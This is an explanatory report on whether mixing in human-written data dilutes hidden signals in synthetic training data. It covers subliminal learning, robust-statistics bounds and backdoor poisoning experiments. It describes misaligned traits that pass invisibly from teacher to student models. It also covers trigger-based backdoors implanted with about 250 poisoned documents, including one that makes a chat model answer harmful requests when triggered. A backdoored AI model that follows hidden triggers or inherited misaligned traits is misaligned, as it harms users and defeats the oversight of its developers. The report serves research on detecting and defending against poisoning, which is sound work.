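# Does mixing in human-written data dilute hidden signals from synthetic training examples?

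## What is a hidden signal in synthetic data, and what does it mean to dilute it?

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a behavioural trait from one language model to another through training text that has no visible connection with the trait. In the best-known case, researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists began to name the owl as its favourite animal. An obvious remedy is to mix the suspect text with ordinary text written by people, so that it makes up a smaller share of the training data. It is not clear that this works, and "dilution" can mean several different operations.

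### How one model comes to train on another's text

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training adjusts the network's weights, a very large set of numbers, so that it predicts well. Developers train a model in stages. They start with pretraining, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. They then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, for instance to improve it at one kind of task.

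Fine-tuning examples used to come mostly from people, who are slow and expensive. Developers now replace some of those examples with synthetic data, which is text that a program generates. In distillation, one use of synthetic data, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the term for cases where the teacher is a stronger model whose ability the developer wants to transfer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable students on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. In experiments on subliminal learning, the teacher is usually no stronger than the student because it is the same model with a trait added, and "teacher" just means the model that writes the examples.

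Developers commonly filter a teacher model's outputs before training a student on them. They hope that a bad habit can't pass to the student if it doesn't appear in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subliminal Learning*.

### The owl experiment

The work first appeared in July 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. The main experiment runs as follows.

1. The researchers start from an existing model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They turn it into a teacher with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, which tells it to love owls.
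2. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers.
3. They throw away every reply that breaks a strict format, so any reply containing a word is gone.
4. They take the original model again, without the instruction about owls, and fine-tune it on the surviving requests and replies. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, in many phrasings.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that the student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite did so 12% of the time. Both students trained on number lists from a GPT-4.1 model, so training on numbers alone cannot explain the gap.

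The process that transmitted a preference for owls can also transmit harmful traits. Cloud and colleagues repeated it with a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. The student still became misaligned. They also found that traits transferred through computer code, and through written-out reasoning on math problems, even after they filtered the reasoning for correct and well-behaved answers.

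To check whether the filter had missed something, the researchers read many examples themselves and asked language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably found the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within the replies destroys the effect, as does paraphrasing in experiments with text. Shuffling keeps the same numbers and changes only their order, so the trait seems to travel at least partly in slight regularities about which number follows which, not just in particular "owl numbers". A hidden signal is a statistical pattern of this sort, which changes a student's behaviour even though readers see nothing in the data related to that behaviour. The carrier is the innocuous material that contains the signal, here the number lists.

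A signal that readers can't see in the data can still be recovered with the right model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, measured how well a model predicts such lists with and without the teacher's instruction in its prompt. Averaged over four animals, the prediction error (the negative log-likelihood) was 0.52 with no instruction and 0.41 with the teacher's instruction. They then searched for an instruction that would make the lists easiest to predict, and 18 of 20 runs produced one that named the animal.

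### Why the starting model matters

Whether a student is "the right model" depends on which model its teacher was based on. Cloud and colleagues found that number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the weights).

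They also proved a theorem that fits this pattern. In plain words: if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. A simplified version of the reasoning is short enough to give. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, the outputs of teacher and student differ by roughly Jδ, where J is the matrix of sensitivities of those outputs to each weight. A gradient step that shrinks the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, with η the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

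δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

and a square cannot be negative. The student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. The prompts can be about numbers while δ is about owls. All that is needed is that δ leaves some mark on the number outputs. With a student that starts from other weights, a different matrix takes the place of one of the two J's, the expression is no longer a square, and its sign could be anything.

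The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, and it covers only a single training step, whereas real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets the theorem as a local statement, valid near the shared starting point. The theorem also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, while the owl teacher had only received an instruction. However, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction acts much like a fixed shift in the model's internal activity.

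Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied what happens over many training steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing gives 10%. On 78% of the steps, training pushed the student towards the teacher's skill, but the push was tiny. The average cosine similarity between the direction of the step and the direction that would improve digit classification was 0.0075, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers subtracted the component towards the teacher's skill from each step, accuracy fell to 10%.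 In this toy case, a very weak push in a consistent direction was enough. Clean data might overwhelm such a weak push, or the push might persist.

Later work has weakened the rule about shared starting models but not overturned it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models. Hu and colleagues note that traits can cross between models when the teacher answers a broad range of ordinary requests instead of number tasks. Even with a shared starting model, transfer is far from guaranteed. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one that could change only through a very small add-on to fixed weights (a low-rank adapter, or LoRA). Any test of dilution therefore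 has to start from a set-up in which the trait transfers.

### Poisoned examples, triggers and backdoors

A poisoned example is a training example that carries an unwanted trait, and a clean example is one that does not. In security research, "poisoned" usually implies an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Here the term also covers traits that nobody planted, because motive makes no difference to dilution. An unchecked number list from a teacher has the same effect on a student as an identical list planted by an attacker. A poisoned example can also look harmless. The owl lists are poisoned in this sense, though each is a good answer to the request for more numbers.

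The owl preference is an unconditional trait, which means it appears on ordinary prompts, such as questions about animals. A backdoor, by contrast, is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt has a particular feature, called the trigger. In one experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote normally until a certain phrase appeared, then switched from English to German. A developer who does not know the trigger may run every standard test without finding the backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the percentage of test prompts on which the implanted behaviour appears, and compare the results for prompts with and without the trigger.

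Clean examples added to dilute a signal can contradict an unconditional trait, because they show other behaviour on the same sort of prompt. But if they lack a backdoor's trigger, they do not contradict the backdoor, because a model can fit them perfectly and still keep it.

### Three things that "dilution" can mean

Two quantities describe how much poison a training set contains. The count is the number of poisoned examples, and the share is that number divided by the size of the whole set.

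Dilution by addition adds clean examples to the training set, so the number of poisoned examples stays the same but their share of the set falls. Dilution by replacement swaps poisoned examples for clean ones without changing the set's size, so both the number and the share fall. People sometimes also use "dilution" to mean training a model on clean data alone after it has already learned the trait.

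Suppose a developer has 5,000 poisoned examples. Used alone, they make up 100% of the training set. Adding 45,000 clean examples lowers their share to 10% of 50,000, and adding 495,000 lowers it to 1% of 500,000. The table compares these cases with ones where clean examples replace poisoned ones and the total stays at 5,000.

| Share of poisoned examples | By addition | By replacement |
|---|---|---|
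| 100% | 5,000 of 5,000 | 5,000 of 5,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 of 50,000 | 500 of 5,000 |
| 1% | 5,000 of 500,000 | 50 of 5,000 |

The share is the same within each row, but in the bottom row one student has trained on a hundred times as many poisoned examples as the other. If an experiment reports only "1% poisoned", we can't tell which case it was. If replacement weakens a trait, we also can't tell from that alone whether the smaller share or the smaller count was responsible.

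Both the share of poisoned examples and their count could matter. The share could matter because each training update follows the average of the examples in its batch. With batches of 32, all 32 examples in each update are poisoned in the undiluted set, while at 1% most batches contain none. The count could matter because one pass through the largest set still includes all 5,000 poisoned examples. They are spread over about 15,600 updates, compared with about 157 in the smallest set, but the clean updates in between may not undo what the poisoned ones did. For backdoors, there is a strong case that the count matters, because Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough whether a model trained on a smaller body of clean text or on one more than twenty times larger.

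The table does not cover clean training that comes after the poisoned training. A model that trains on 5,000 poisoned examples and then on 45,000 clean ones gets the same count and overall share of poisoned examples as a model that trains on the mixture. But when the poisoned examples all come first, the trait may be fully formed before the model trains on any clean ones, and the clean data then has to remove it. When Souly and colleagues continued to train backdoored models on clean text, the attack success rate declined slowly, at a pace that varied with how they had originally mixed in the poison. Results about mixing do not necessarily apply to later clean-up, or vice versa.

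### Clean does not have to mean human-written

Most of the controlled experiments use clean examples written by a model, not the ordinary human text suggested in the opening paragraph. In most of the experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which studies adding and substituting clean data, the original model writes the clean examples in answer to the same kind of request, but without the instruction that produced the trait. The clean number lists that Blank and colleagues use as a control also come from a model, under a neutral instruction. This is a sensible choice, because if the clean examples were newspaper articles and the poisoned ones were number lists, researchers could not tell whether a change in the student came from the subject, the format or the author.

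This leaves a gap between the evidence and the practice it is supposed to inform, because a developer who adds human-written text to a synthetic data set normally changes all of those things at once. Human-written text isn't necessarily clean either, since an attacker can write poisoned documents by hand and put them on the public web, where developers collect much of their pretraining data.

A developer has a fixed number of poisoned examples, does not know which they are, and can add as much other text as the budget allows. The practical question is whether the trait those examples teach fades as their share of the data falls, or persists as long as there are enough of them. Clarke and colleagues report cases in which adding clean examples made a trait stronger, so the answer may also depend on how closely the added text resembles the poisoned examples.

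## Why does robust statistics say that more clean data should help?

Robust statistics studies how far a minority of bad data can pull an estimate away from the truth. Most of its results depend on the share of bad data, not the count. Adding clean data lowers that share, so on this theory the damage should shrink towards zero.

### The contamination model

The standard set-up comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who asked in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992) how to find the centre of a bell curve when some observations come from elsewhere. In Huber's contamination model, the data come from the mixture

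(1−ε)P + εQ,

where P is the clean distribution, Q is any distribution at all, and ε is the contaminated share. The task is to learn about P without knowing which points came from Q.

The model allows Q, the distribution of poisoned examples, to overlap almost completely with P, the distribution of clean ones. It can therefore describe the owl teacher's number lists as draws from Q, with P as the distribution of lists the same teacher would have written without its instruction. With k poisoned and m clean examples, the poisoned fraction is ε = k/(k+m), so adding clean examples raises m and lowers ε.

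Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, work mainly with a harsher model than Huber's. In their strong contamination model, an adversary inspects the clean sample and then replaces up to a share ε of it with anything. Adding clean data to dilute poisoned examples is closer to Huber's model, because whoever wrote the poisoned examples normally hasn't seen the clean ones that a developer adds later.

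### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

An error of n × D in one of n measurements shifts their average by D. A single bad measurement can therefore move the average any distance if its error is large enough. A larger sample doesn't prevent this, because a larger error can still move the average just as far.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the largest share of bad data it can tolerate before that data can move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean and one half for the median. Bad points can move the median without limit only once they are as numerous as the clean ones. The median's worst-case error also grows slowly until bad points make up nearly half the data. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that, on Gaussian data with between a fifth and a half of the n points bad, this error grows like √log(en/(n−2k)),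 where k is the number of bad points. At 45% contamination, that is only about 1.8 standard deviations, times a constant.

A breakdown point of one half doesn't tell us how wrong the median is when 0.1% of the data is bad. For that we need a short calculation. Let the clean data be Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and put every bad point far to the right, which is the worst place for them. The median of the mixture is the value t with half of all the data below it. Only clean points lie below t, so

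(1−ε) · Φ((t−μ)/σ) = 1/2,

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For small ε, this makes Φ about 1/2 + ε/2. The curve's height at its centre is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so covering an extra ε/2 of probability takes a step of (ε/2)/0.4 ≈ 1.25ε. The median moves by about 1.25εσ, and it makes no difference how far out the bad points are.

An adversary who can also delete clean points from the left can double this. *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (2023) uses the general principle that the contaminated median stays close to the range between the clean sample's quantiles at 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε.

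In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. The same number of bad points would make up 0.25% of a sample of 100,000 and move the median by 0.0031σ, but in a sample of 10 million they would make up 0.0025% and move it by 0.000031σ. For adult heights with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, those shifts are about 0.2 millimetres and 0.002 millimetres.

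Chance alone moves the median by more than the contamination does. The standard error of a Gaussian median is about 1.25σ/√n, so the ratio of the contamination shift to the sampling error is k/√n, where k is the number of bad points. That ratio is 0.79 for the smaller sample and 0.079 for the larger. In this example, then, adding clean data shrinks the effect of a fixed number of bad points both in absolute terms and relative to the sampling error.

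Even the mean benefits from dilution if the bad values have a fixed size. If each of the 250 bad points lies 1,000σ from the clean mean, together they shift the mean by 2.5σ in a sample of 100,000 points and by 0.025σ in a sample of 10 million. Adding clean data fails to reduce this shift only when the bad values can grow along with the sample.

### How much damage a given share can do

A better estimator than the median could not remove the error altogether, because contamination can make two different clean distributions indistinguishable. Take two Gaussians whose means differ by a small multiple of εσ. They overlap almost entirely, so an adversary can add a little data to the first where the second has higher density, and a little to the second where the first has higher density, until the two mixtures are identical. Even infinitely many samples would then not reveal which Gaussian was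 the clean one. Diakonikolas and Kane show by this argument that every estimator has a worst-case error of order ε, even in Huber's milder model. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) puts the lower bound at about ε/2 in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a one-dimensional Gaussian of known spread, that converts to the same 1.25εσ, so the median is already close to the best possible.

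More data therefore stops helping if the share stays the same. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, give the best achievable error for data with finite variance. Up to constant factors, and with probability 1−δ, it is

σ(√(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε).

The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as n grows, while the second does not depend on n. With a contaminated share of 0.25% and 95% confidence, the second term overtakes the first at roughly 1,500 observations. Beyond that point, buying more text from the same contaminated supplier helps little. Adding clean text still helps because it reduces the contaminated share, which lowers the second term.

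How quickly the error falls depends on what we can assume about the clean data. The table shows the order of the unavoidable error in estimating a mean, as reported by Diakonikolas and Kane and by de Juan and Mazuelas, and the value of each formula for 250 bad points. It omits constant factors, so comparisons within a row mean more than any single entry.

| Assumption about the clean data | Error of order | 250 in 100,000 | 250 in 10 million |
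|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ε | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.0061 | 0.000081 |
| Finite variance only | √ε | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Infinite variance, finite moment of order 1.5 | ε^(1/3) | 0.14 | 0.029 |

A hundredfold dilution cuts the error a hundredfold in the top row but less than fivefold in the bottom one. The difference comes from rare, extreme values that are genuine. A distribution with standard deviation σ can have a share ε of its points at a distance of σ/√ε, and those points contribute ε × σ/√ε = √ε·σ to its mean. Discarding such points when they are real, or keeping them when they are planted, makes the estimate wrong by that amount. This is rarely a problem for Gaussian data, because real points almost never lie that far out.

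Heavy tails also change how contamination compares with noise. With finite variance and a fixed count k of bad points, the contamination term is √(k/n) and the noise term is √(log(2/δ)/n). Both fall at the same rate, so contamination doesn't become negligible relative to noise as n grows, unlike with Gaussian data. With 250 bad points and 95% confidence, the contamination term stays about eight times the noise term however large the sample becomes, although the error still goes to zero.

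These results are about single numbers, but a language model has billions of weights. In d dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately can give a total error of order ε√d, because the small errors in each coordinate add up. Other simple generalisations of the median do no better. Tukey's median does better but is impractical to compute. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, describes this as a dilemma that lasted until 2016, when researchers found the first efficient method whose error, for Gaussian data, does not grow with the dimension. Part of the difficulty also arises with hidden signals. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that in high dimensions nobody can pick out the bad points one by one, even when together they move the mean a long way. The efficient methods instead search for directions in which the whole data set varies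 more than clean data should.

### Malicious noise

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, studies a problem much closer to learning a behaviour than estimating an average is. In it, a program learns a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples. Each example is genuine with probability 1−β. Otherwise, it comes from an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the true rule and the learner's state. The learner succeeds if its rule is wrong on less than a chosen fraction *a* of clean examples. Kearns and Li call this fraction ε, but ε already stands for the contaminated share here.

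They proved that for almost any interesting class of rules, no learner can reach an error of a unless

β < a/(1+a),

which is the limit usually written ε/(1+ε). For 90% accuracy, fewer than about 9% of the examples can be malicious.

The proof adapts the trick with the two Gaussians. It uses two candidate rules that agree on common cases and disagree on two rare ones, u and w. The first rule labels u positive and w negative, and the second does the reverse. Under either rule, the rare positive case makes up a fraction a of the genuine positive examples. If the first rule is true, the adversary inserts w labelled as positive, and if the second is true, it inserts u labelled as positive. When β = a/(1+a), genuine and planted rare cases are equally frequent, so the positive examples look the same whichever rule is true. The adversary does the same with the negative examples. The learner can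 then only guess which rule is true, and *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* notes that the limit holds for any sample size.

Rearranging the limit shows that a malicious share β leaves an error of at least β/(1−β) in the worst case. For 250 malicious examples among 100,000, that is 0.25%, and among 10 million it is 0.0025%. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) recall a matching upper bound. For any class of rules that is learnable at all, a brute-force search for the rule that agrees with the most training examples brings the error down to a constant multiple of β. The search is usually far too slow to run, but the bound shows that the data contain enough information to overcome the bad examples.

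Learners can handle many more random errors than adversarial ones. Kearns and Li contrast their limit with earlier results on labels that flip at random, where learners of some classes can tolerate nearly half the labels being wrong because random errors cancel. The effects of a teacher's trait don't cancel this way. The owl-loving teacher tilts all its lists in a consistent direction, so the adversarial bounds are the safer guide even when nobody intended harm.

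Every limit so far is exactly or approximately a power of k/n, so it goes to zero as the corpus grows if the count k stays fixed. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) similarly conjecture, in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, that the number of poisoned examples a defence can tolerate grows in proportion to the size of the training set.

### Ordinary training is not a robust estimator

All these guarantees apply to procedures designed to resist bad data, which developers do not use to train language models. Each training step follows the average gradient over a batch, and an average has a breakdown point of zero.

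In practice, a single example cannot lie infinitely far out. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) cap the length of the gradient at every step of their pretraining runs in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. This common precaution limits how far one batch can move the weights. It makes training more like taking a mean when the bad values have a fixed size, a case where dilution did work. But a cap on each step does not stop many small pushes in the same direction from adding up, like those that Kitkana and Arora measured in their digit classifier.

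Halder and colleagues proved what should happen in a well-behaved case. Suppose training minimises the mixed loss

(1−ε)·L_P(θ) + ε·L_Q(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, L_P is the average loss on clean data and L_Q the average loss on poisoned data. Suppose also that both losses are smooth and that the clean loss has a proper minimum at θ₀, curving upwards in every direction. Then for small ε the best weights move to

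θ₀ − εH⁻¹g,

where H is the curvature of the clean loss at θ₀ and g is the difference between the poisoned and clean gradients there. The shift is proportional to ε. The clean loss, however, is flat at its minimum, so a small step away from it raises the loss only by the square of the step. The damage to clean performance is of order ε². Diluting a hundredfold should then reduce it ten-thousandfold, which is more optimistic than anything in the table.

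A model with one weight, θ, shows why more clean data should help. Let the clean loss be hθ²/2, which has curvature h and its minimum at zero, and let the poisoned loss be −θ, which always favours a larger θ. If a small fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the mixed loss is lowest at about θ = ε/h, where the clean loss has risen by ε²/(2h).

Only a quantity that is at its minimum on clean data shrinks with the square of ε. The probability that a student names the owl is not at a minimum, so under the same assumptions it would change in proportion to ε, like the weights. A hidden trait could therefore fade a hundredfold while the loss that developers monitor improves ten-thousandfold. Also, if clean data barely constrains some direction in the space of weights, h is small there and even a weak pull moves the weights a long way. If clean data does not constrain the direction at all, h is zero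 and the theorem no longer applies.

### What happened in the pretraining runs

Halder and colleagues compared the theorem with real training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They mixed in chat-style exchanges in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger and the reply was random characters in one set of runs and French text in the other. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean model of the same size on the same number of tokens with the same schedule. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so for small changes the two rise together.

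The rise fitted a power law, Cεᵃ, rather than ε². The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and the amount of training. Early in training a was near 1, and it then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. By the end of the planned training, both C and a were higher in larger models. The benefit of dilution depends on a. Cutting the share a hundredfold reduces the damage by a factor of 10,000 if a is 2, by 100 if a is 1, by 10 if a is 0.5, and by only 1.6 if a is 0.1.

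These runs are limited evidence about adding clean data, because every model of a given size trained on the same number of tokens. Clean data replaced the other data instead of being added to it, so the other data's share and count fell together. The researchers also used larger shares than most backdoor studies, because they wanted to see overall quality decline, and they say the behaviour at very small shares needs more experiments.

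### Why the smooth case fails

Early stopping is the simplest explanation for why the change in loss might not scale with ε². Developers stop training before the clean loss reaches its minimum. The loss still has a slope at that point, so a small displacement changes it in proportion to ε, which accounts for an exponent near 1. A mixture of a linear and a quadratic term could also look like a fractional power over a narrow range of shares, but Halder and colleagues argue that the linear term does not explain the exponents in their larger models.

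Their explanation rests on heavy tails, the same feature that turned ε into √ε in the table. Suppose a learner clips extreme values at some level τ. Lowering τ limits the influence of the poison but discards more of the genuine information in rare examples. If the lost information shrinks like τ^(−b) and the influence of the poison grows like ετ^c, the best τ balances the two, and the damage to clean loss is of order ε^(2b/(b+c)). This exponent is always below 2 and need not be a whole number. With very light tails, b becomes large and the exponent approaches 2.

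An exact answer exists for a simplified regression problem in which each training example bears on just one of many coordinates. It depends on how much clean data each coordinate receives. When every coordinate has plenty, the clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones everywhere, and the poisoned share ε determines how strongly the poison affects each coordinate. When there are about as many coordinates as examples, a typical coordinate has only a handful of clean examples, too few to outweigh a poisoned one. In that case ε determines how many coordinates go wrong but hardly affects how wrong each of them is. For tails where the probability of exceeding u falls as 1/u², the exponent is 1 when every coordinate has plenty of clean data and 0.5 when a typical coordinate has only a handful of clean examples.

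A coordinate in this problem is something like a fact that few documents mention. If three web pages discuss an obscure village and one of them is false, adding ten million pages about other subjects will lower the overall share of false pages without correcting anything about the village. On this view, clean data helps when it covers the same subjects as the poisoned data.

The argument is less secure for language models than for the regression problem. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like clipping, because training learns steep directions of the loss quickly and leaves shallow ones unfinished, and the poison has most of its leverage in the shallow ones. In a model with 168 million parameters they found a great many very shallow directions, as their argument requires. They describe the rest as a modelling hypothesis, and other mechanisms could produce similar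 curves. Whatever the mechanism, the damage to clean loss goes to zero as the poisoned share does, as long as the exponent is above zero.

### An average over clean inputs

In every case, the error that goes to zero is measured against clean data. In the median example, it is the error in estimating the clean average. Kearns and Li count mistakes on examples from the clean distribution, and they note that a learner may in effect ignore very rare cases, since these "contribute a negligible amount of error". Halder and colleagues also tested their models on poisoned text, which contains the trigger, but plotted their scaling curves from clean text alone.

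With 250 malicious examples among 10 million, the floor on the average error is 0.0025%, or one clean input in 40,000. A model could meet that standard and still give the wrong answer every time on any kind of prompt rarer than that. If one prompt in 100,000 asks for a favourite animal, a student that always names the owl is well within the limit. A model that always obeys a backdoor is too, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text.

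## Does a backdoor need a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the corpus?

In experiments, simple backdoors survive dilution, and the number of poisoned documents predicts their success far better than their share of the corpus. The number needed ranges from about 20 examples in one fine-tuning experiment to more than 50,000 documents for a harder behaviour.

### Why researchers counted in percentages

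Studies of data poisoning have usually stated the amount of poison as a percentage of the training set. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared attacks on image classifiers and found that success at a fixed percentage could depend strongly on the size of the dataset. They therefore judged the percentage "not a useful metric for comparisons" across papers.

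Researchers kept measuring poisoning by share after the objection was raised. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on backdoors focused on shares of 5% or less. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) still reports its results by share, and finds that three attacks on a model that answers questions about images all failed at 0.1%.

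In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set the amount of poison as a percentage of the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then turned each model into a chatbot using clean data and tested four behaviours. Three left a measurable effect: writing gibberish after a trigger, repeating the prompt after a trigger, and a general preference for one product or false claim, which needed no trigger. The fourth, a trigger that unlocks harmful answers, did not survive. They also lowered the poisoned share for the gibberish backdoor by factors of ten, and it still worked at 0.001%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) later repeated two of these attacks in one shared pretraining run, again setting the amount of poison as a percentage.

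Every model in the 2024 study trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant the same million poisoned tokens, and the results fit a required share and a required count equally well. The two explanations make different predictions only when the corpus grows. An attack that needs 0.1% of the tokens would need 260 million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 260 billion, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. A larger corpus would offer no extra protection if the attack needs only a fixed count.

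### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

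The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger appended, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Random text has high perplexity, so a working backdoor raises perplexity when the trigger is present. An increase above 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

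The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each corpus that was. Its last column gives the number of poisoned documents a model had been trained on when the gap began to appear. Those numbers come from plots published by Anthropic, an AI developer whose researchers took part in the study.

| Model size | Corpus (billion tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Poisoned documents read before the gap opened |
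|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12, 24 | 0.007%, 0.0035%, 0.0018% | 150–250 |
| 2 billion | 20, 40, 80 | 0.0021%, 0.001%, 0.0005% | 100–200 |
| 7 billion | 140 | 0.0003% | 100–125 |
| 13 billion | 260 | 0.00016% | 100–125 |

The half and double runs provide the best test of whether adding clean text dilutes the poison, because the model stays the same while the amount of clean text changes fourfold. The gap opened after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in all three corpora. Comparing the 250-document and 500-document runs of the same model provides a similar test. After 200 poisoned documents, the 250-document run has trained on twice as much clean text as the 500-document run, yet their curves nearly coincide, especially in the larger models.

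Of the four standard runs with 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model was the least affected, even though poisoned text made up the largest share of its corpus. Its gap opened last, about three quarters of the way through training, and reached only about 240, while the others ended at 400 or more. If the share determined how well the attack worked, this model should have been the most affected. With 500 documents, the difference between sizes disappeared, and all four models ended with gaps of about 355 to 460.

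The last column also shows that the gap began to appear at 100 to 125 documents in the two largest models, so runs with 100 documents may have failed because they ended slightly too early.

The older percentage results and Souly and colleagues' results are both compatible with a threshold of a few hundred thousand poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues' failed runs contained about 168,000 poisoned tokens, and their successful runs contained 420,000 or more. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish poisoning clearly worked at 0.001% (a million tokens) and above, and the next lower share they tried was 100,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the poisoned documents differed and Zhang and colleagues measured success only after further clean training.

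### Mixing rate and batch density

Full pretraining takes too much compute to repeat for many variations, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%.

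By the time they had processed the same number of poisoned examples, runs with the lowest share of poisoned data had trained on about fifty times as much text as runs with the highest. Attack success rates, plotted against the number of poisoned examples, still followed nearly the same curve. The models also seldom switched language after a phrase that merely resembled the trigger.

The arrangement of poison within batches mattered somewhat. The researchers varied how often a batch contained poison (every batch, every second or every fifth) and how much of such a batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%). The spacing had little effect, but with more poison in each poisoned batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor, although slightly fewer updates. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so a single update used about 100 poisoned examples at 10% and about 500 at 50%.

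Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor, so extra poisoned examples within one step add little. If they are right, the number of poisoned documents matters partly because it determines how many steps include any poison. In ordinary pretraining the two numbers are nearly the same, because 250 documents scattered through billions of tokens rarely land in the same batch.

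They also tested whether earlier training on clean text makes a model harder to poison. They took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training and trained each at the same learning rate on only poisoned batches. The backdoor reached a high success rate in all three after four batches, so training on about four times as much clean text beforehand gave no visible protection.

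### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so experiments can vary the poisoned share much more widely. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The training sets contained harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer, an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger and a refusal, and harmless instructions with ordinary answers. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate.

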